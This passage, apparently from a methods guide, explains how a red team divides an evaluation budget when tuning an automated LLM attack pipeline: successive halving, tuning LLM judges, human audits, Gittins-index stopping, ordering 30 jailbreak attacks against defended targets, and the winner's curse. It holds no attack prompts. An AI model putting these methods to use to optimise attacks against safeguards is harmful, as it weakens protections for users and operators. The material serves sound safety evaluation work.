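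## Dividing the budget and confirming the winner

The invented pipeline's budget is enough to test only six configurations properly, at about 1,500 episodes each. Most searches have far more candidates, and most candidates aren't worth testing that thoroughly. A team can instead test all of them briefly, drop the weak ones and use the remaining episodes to test the rest further.

### Successive halving

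Successive halving turns this idea into a fixed schedule. It divides the budget equally among several rounds. In each round it gives every remaining configuration the same number of episodes, then drops the worse half, so each survivor gets twice as many episodes in the next round. With a budget of 10,000 episodes, six rounds narrow 64 configurations to one.

| Round | Configurations | Episodes each |
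|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 26 |
| 2 | 32 | 52 |
| 3 | 16 | 104 |
| 4 | 8 | 208 |
| 5 | 4 | 417 |
| 6 | 2 | 833 |

Suppose one configuration has a true success rate of 8% and the other 63 have 4%. The judge's errors raise the observed rates to 11% and 8%. In 26 episodes, the good configuration averages 2.9 judged successes and each of the others averages 2.1. The good one gets none 0.89²⁶ ≈ 5% of the time, compared with 0.92²⁶ ≈ 11% for each of the others. If ties are broken at random, the good configuration survives the first round about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for any other. So the first round, which removes the most configurations, is not much better than chance at keeping the good one.

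Later rounds are more reliable. By a normal approximation, with fresh episodes in every round, the good configuration is the final pick a little over one time in three. That is poor, but better than the roughly one time in five expected from giving all 64 configurations 156 episodes each and picking the top score.

Starting with eight configurations makes every round more reliable, and the good configuration wins about 96% of the time if it is among the eight. But eight chosen at random would include it only one time in eight. A team should therefore shorten the list only if it has some evidence about which configurations to leave out, such as results from an earlier target.

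### Low-fidelity scores

Fidelity is how complete an evaluation is. Multi-fidelity search uses incomplete evaluations, which use less of the budget, to decide which configurations to evaluate more fully. Successive halving does this by varying the number of episodes. A team could also lower fidelity by using fewer turns, shorter documents or easier goals.

Running fewer episodes on randomly chosen goals makes a score noisier but doesn't bias it. The other shortcuts can bias scores enough to change the ranking. Suppose a gradual strategy succeeds in 10% of ten-turn episodes but never within three turns, while a direct one succeeds 3% of the time at either length. With enough episodes, a three-turn test will rank the direct strategy first, and running more three-turn episodes will only increase confidence in that wrong ranking.

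Wu and colleagues measured their seven systems under 932 fidelity settings, which combine three to five factors such as the difficulty of the tasks and the number of requests. They report that scores and costs don't always move in one direction as these factors change, whereas older benchmarks are usually built on the assumption that a larger evaluation costs more and is more accurate. A team therefore can't assume that a half-sized test will get it halfway to the full test's score or cost.

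The team can use its logs to help choose the number of turns. In ten-turn episodes where the attacker model didn't know the limit, the team can count how many successes came after the third turn and check whether some strategies depend on those later turns more than others.

### Tuning the judge

A team can also tune the judge's settings in the same way if it has human verdicts to compare against. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) did this in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* for judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers. They searched 4,480 configurations, which combined seven open-weight models, four temperatures, 80 prompts and the option of judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The prompts varied the format of the verdict and whether the judge first had to do something else, such as explain its choice.

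The human verdicts came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers and can also call a tie. The objective was agreement with those people, so a judge couldn't raise its score by becoming more lenient, as it could have if the optimiser had tuned it on its own verdicts.

Salinas and colleagues also considered an objective that compares the judge's ranking of whole chatbots with the human ranking. They tested both objectives on 6,500 judgements by two sizes of the same model. The rank correlations were 0.90 for the 32-billion-weight model and 0.88 for the 72-billion-weight one, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, so rank correlation couldn't distinguish the two models. Their agreement with people was 48% and 50%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points each. Choosing agreement, the less noisy objective, reduced the cost of every later comparison.

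In the first of the search's three rounds, all 4,480 configurations judged 400 comparisons each. The best 1,200 configurations judged 1,200 each in the second round, and the best 400 judged 3,548 each in the third. With 400 comparisons, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is far more informative than 26 episodes with two or three successes.

At each cut, the search ranked configurations by accuracy and cost, using non-dominated sorting. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The sort gives the top rank to every configuration that no other dominates, sets those aside, and repeats the process on the rest. A cheap judge with 45% agreement and an expensive one with 49% can therefore both survive, while a judge with higher cost and lower agreement than either ranks below them.

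Salinas and colleagues estimate that the search cost about $2,000, compared with $2 million for testing the same judges by the methods of two popular benchmarks. Early elimination explains only a small part of the saving, since it cut the number of judgements by a factor of about three, from 15.9 million to about 4.7 million. Much of the rest presumably came from the cheaper objective.

Among the 100 configurations with the highest agreement after the first round, the choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the format of the verdict. The best format gave each answer a score from 0 to 10. Judging in both orders helped, while higher temperatures and asking for an explanation hurt. Salinas and colleagues caution that reasoning models may change these findings.

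They then tested the best judge in each of three size classes on new data. The table also includes a rule that always prefers the longer answer, and the judge from Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, running on GPT-4o mini. Random guessing scores 33% on Chatbot Arena because a tie is a third possible outcome.

| Judge | Agreement, Chatbot Arena | Cost per 1,000 judgements | Agreement, PandaLM test set |
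|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 42% | none | 60% |
| Tuned, small | 45% | $0.21 | 67% |
| Tuned, medium | 47% | $0.48 | 78% |
| Tuned, large | 49% | $0.48 | 76% |
| Arena-Hard | 50% | $1.20 | not tested |

On Chatbot Arena, tuning made the judge cheaper but not more accurate. The large judge did slightly worse than the medium one on PandaLM and when both ranked chatbots on Arena-Hard's questions. These differences may be noise, but they are a reason to test a tuned judge on data that differs from the tuning data.

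A red team would need an objective other than agreement with people, because when attacks rarely succeed, a judge that misses every success still agrees with people nearly every time. A better objective is to minimize the number of episodes the judge needs to tell two configurations apart, which depends on its false positive and false negative rates. The team should also compare these rates across attack styles. Salinas and colleagues didn't select against biases when choosing judges. They found that judges with higher agreement changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, but they warn that a preference for long or polished answers may have become worse, and an attacker model could exploit that preference.

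### Buying human verdicts during the search

Even a well-tuned judge may be biased towards one configuration. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* that collecting more judge scores can't fix this. For example, two configurations might each get a judge score of 1 half the time, whether their true averages are 0.6 and 0.4 or the reverse. The judge's scores look the same in both cases, so any rule based only on them must pick the worse configuration at least half the time in one of the cases.

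In each round, their method, PP-LUCB, runs the configuration with the highest estimated success rate and the rival with the highest upper confidence bound. The judge scores both episodes. For each episode, the method then decides at random whether to pay for a human verdict. The probability is always above zero and is higher where the judge has been less accurate. The method estimates each success rate with the weighted correction described earlier for spot checks, and it stops when the leader's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound. The bounds are valid simultaneously at all times, so a team can check the results after every episode without raising the risk of a wrong choice above the level it accepted, such as 5%.

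Ao and colleagues tested this on simulated configurations with success rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. They counted each judge score as 1 unit and each human verdict as 20. Directing human checks to where the judge erred most took 809 units on average, compared with 1,552 for checking a random 10% of episodes. In another test, a simpler adaptive rule took 1,442 units and random checks took 1,603, while having people check everything required 10,500.

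I would be cautious about these figures. By the paper's formula for the bounds, separating 70% from 60% should take about 2,000 judge scores for each of the two leading configurations, which already uses 4,000 units of the budget. The experiments may therefore have used a looser stopping rule than described. The paper also reports that the judge alone never found the best configuration, but the simulated judge had the same bias for all four, which shouldn't change their order.

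The published bounds would be too wide for the invented pipeline in any case because, like the UCB bonus, they allow for a variance of up to 0.25 in the judge's scores. With these bounds, distinguishing a 4% success rate from 8% would take more than 12,000 episodes per configuration, compared with about 1,500 in a test whose size is fixed in advance. The weighted estimate is still useful in a fixed-size test.

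A longer version of the paper also lets several configurations share one human reference, such as the correct answer to a question. In a simulation with three configurations and a 5% accepted risk of error, the theoretically optimal allocation cost 4,585 units, while running all three every time cost 4,316. The theory guarantees the lowest cost only as the accepted risk approaches zero.

### When another test is worth its price

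PP-LUCB keeps testing until it has separated the best configuration from the second best, even if the two are nearly equal. A team that only wants a good configuration could stop much earlier. In *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, Xie, He and Cao (2026) weigh the possible gain from more testing against its cost.

A team can divide its testing budget using the Gittins index, which is the smallest guaranteed reward it would accept instead of testing a configuration further. Suppose one more test will reveal that a configuration's success rate is either 4% or 12%, with equal probability, and that the test costs as much as one percentage point of success is worth. If the team can fall back on an alternative with a known rate of α%, testing is worth (12 + α)/2 − 1 on average. This equals α when α is 10, so the index is 10%, higher than the configuration's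 expected rate of 8%. Greater uncertainty or a cheaper test raises the index.

The GittinsEval method runs a small batch of tests on the configuration with the highest index, updates its estimate and repeats. It stops when the configuration with the highest index has already had a full evaluation. If the user wants an answer sooner, the method returns the configuration with the highest estimate after subtracting one standard deviation, which guards against choosing a configuration because it scored well on a few tests. Costs come from published API prices, and the user sets how much a point of performance is worth.

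Xie and colleagues tested this on stored results from question-answering, mathematics and chatbot benchmarks, with between 103 and 1,500 configurations in each problem. They compared it with methods including UCB, Thompson sampling and BOHB, which combines Bayesian optimisation with a form of successive halving. GittinsEval often found a configuration almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything, and it typically stopped at 1% to 10%. Thompson sampling did about as well on two benchmarks when all tests cost the same, and BOHB and another Bayesian method sometimes did better on subjects with few questions.

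Xie and colleagues chose the starting estimates for the better of the two versions of GittinsEval using average scores from the same benchmarks used to test it. They also used those benchmarks to choose the batch sizes and the weight on cost. A team with a new pipeline wouldn't have that information. The other version starts from a success rate of 50%, give or take 20 points, and assumes the largest possible variance for a yes-or-no score. With an observed rate of 8%, that variance would give each episode less than a third of the weight it should have. A red team would have to set the starting rate and the variance from its own early results.

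### When a fixed order is enough

Evaluators can sometimes use past results to choose which attacks to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares four ways to order a library of 30 published attacks. Each goal gets up to five attempts, and testing stops at the first success.

The simplest rule ranks the attacks by their past success rates on 50 other goals and never changes the order. The second has GPT-4o reorder the list for each goal, using descriptions of the attacks and the target. The third, Thompson sampling, starts from the past rates and updates its estimates after each completed goal. The fourth combines GPT-4o's ranking with similar feedback from completed goals. The table gives the share of goals on which at least one of the five attempts succeeded.

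| Target and defence | Fixed order | GPT-4o order | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-26B, none | 90% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, none | 77% | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, Backtranslation | 62% | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | 51% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, Llama Guard | 19% | 28% | 25% | 35% |

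On the first two targets, the fixed order did as well as any adaptive rule. It did better than Thompson sampling on the first attempt, succeeding on 92% and 59% of goals compared with 86% and 50%. This was partly because Thompson sampling gave the past results the weight of only five attempts, although they came from 50 goals, so it used attempts to relearn what the team already knew.

Feedback was more useful when a defence made the old ranking of attacks wrong. With Llama Guard in place, the top-ranked attack fell out of the top ten and the seventh-ranked one became the best. With no past results, Thompson sampling succeeded on 40% of GPT-5.2's goals at the first attempt, compared with 5% for a random order.

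The paper counts attack tokens and scheduler tokens separately. On undefended GPT-5.2, GPT-4o with feedback reduced attack tokens from 3,535 to 2,446 per goal, but scheduling used 11,885. About 90% of the scheduler's input tokens were cached and therefore cheaper, but even if they were free, the remaining 1,200 or so would exceed the 1,089 attack tokens saved. Thompson sampling saved just as many attack tokens with no scheduling calls.

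A red team with results from a similar target should therefore begin with a fixed order and switch to an adaptive rule if the top-ranked attacks start failing. With five attempts per goal, the hypothetical judge would record at least one false success on 23% of goals where every attempt failed, which is higher than the fixed order's score against Llama Guard.

### The winner's curse

All these methods pick a configuration partly because it scored high. Luck helps produce high scores, so the chosen configuration's score overstates its true performance on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also inflated the record score in Bayesian optimisation.

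Suppose the team behind the invented pipeline tests 50 configurations with 200 episodes each, which uses the whole budget. All 50 are equally good, with an observed rate of 8%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 1.9 points

The highest of 50 independent normal draws is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best configuration is expected to show about 12%. The search therefore appears to have raised the success rate by half, even though it has found no real improvement. Correcting for the judge's error rates exaggerates the gain further, because it converts 12% to an estimated true rate of about 9%, more than twice the real 4%.

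The bias depends more on the number of episodes per configuration than on the number of configurations. With ten equally good configurations and 1,000 episodes each, the winner would score about 9.3%. In the last round of successive halving, with two equally good configurations and 833 fresh episodes each, it would score about 8.5%. That figure needs to exclude the earlier rounds, because the finalists advanced partly through luck in those rounds.

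The winner's curse still applies when a team uses human labels to choose the winner. It also applies when a team picks the best of several judges, the best saved version of an attacker model, or the moment in a run when the score peaked. The only full remedy is to measure the chosen configuration again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

### Confirming the result

The team should reserve the money for this second measurement before the search begins. Otherwise the search will probably use it up, since there is always another promising configuration to try. In the invented pipeline, distinguishing a true rate of 4% from one of 8% takes about 700 episodes per configuration if people check every judged success. Two configurations therefore need 1,400 episodes, or $700, and about 130 human checks, which leaves 8,600 episodes for the search.

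When the search ends, the team writes down one configuration, the number of episodes it will run and the size of improvement it is looking for. It also stops changing the attacker model's weights and the judge's prompt. This prevents a second winner's curse, which would inflate the reported score if the team took five finalists into the confirmation and reported the best.

It then runs the chosen configuration side by side with the default, which it used before tuning. The default's old score isn't a fair comparison because the vendor may have changed the target since then. It alternates episodes between the two configurations so that any further change to the target affects both about equally.

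Both configurations run once on each goal in a set that was drawn from the same population as the search goals, set aside at the start, and never used in the search. This rules out a configuration that overfit to the search goals. The new goals should come from different families, since rewordings of the old goals would not reveal the overfitting.

The team also uses new random seeds and has the attacker model write new attacks, because replaying stored attacks would test those particular texts, some of which may have worked once by luck. With new seeds, a configuration does well only if it regularly produces working attacks.

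A second judge, preferably a program or a model from a different family, scores the same replies as the first, which requires no new calls to the target. If the improvement appears only in the first judge's scores, the optimiser has probably exploited errors specific to that judge. Even an improvement in both sets of scores may come from a shared error, because judges often make the same errors.

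People therefore have to check a sample, without knowing which configuration produced each reply. The sample should include every judged success, if the budget allows, and a random selection of judged failures from both configurations. The random selection matters more than the quality of the judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method that combines model judges with randomly chosen human checks. In its simulations, the confidence intervals stayed valid when the judges were all biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82, and when they all failed on the same 8% of cases. Poor judges only increase the number of human labels the team needs for the same precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate that number from how well the judges' ratings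 predict the human ones.

If the improvement disappears even under the old judge, the cause is either luck or overfitting to the old goals. The team can find out which by rerunning both configurations on some of the old goals with new seeds. If the improvement returns, the cause is probably overfitting rather than luck, and otherwise it was probably luck.

Tuning may have helped even if the confirmation fails. With 700 episodes per configuration, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8%, but the same chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would take about 2,350 per configuration, nearly half the budget. The team should keep the default unless its budget covers the larger test. If it wants to try the runner-up instead, it needs another set of unused goals, because it has already used the first set to reject a configuration.
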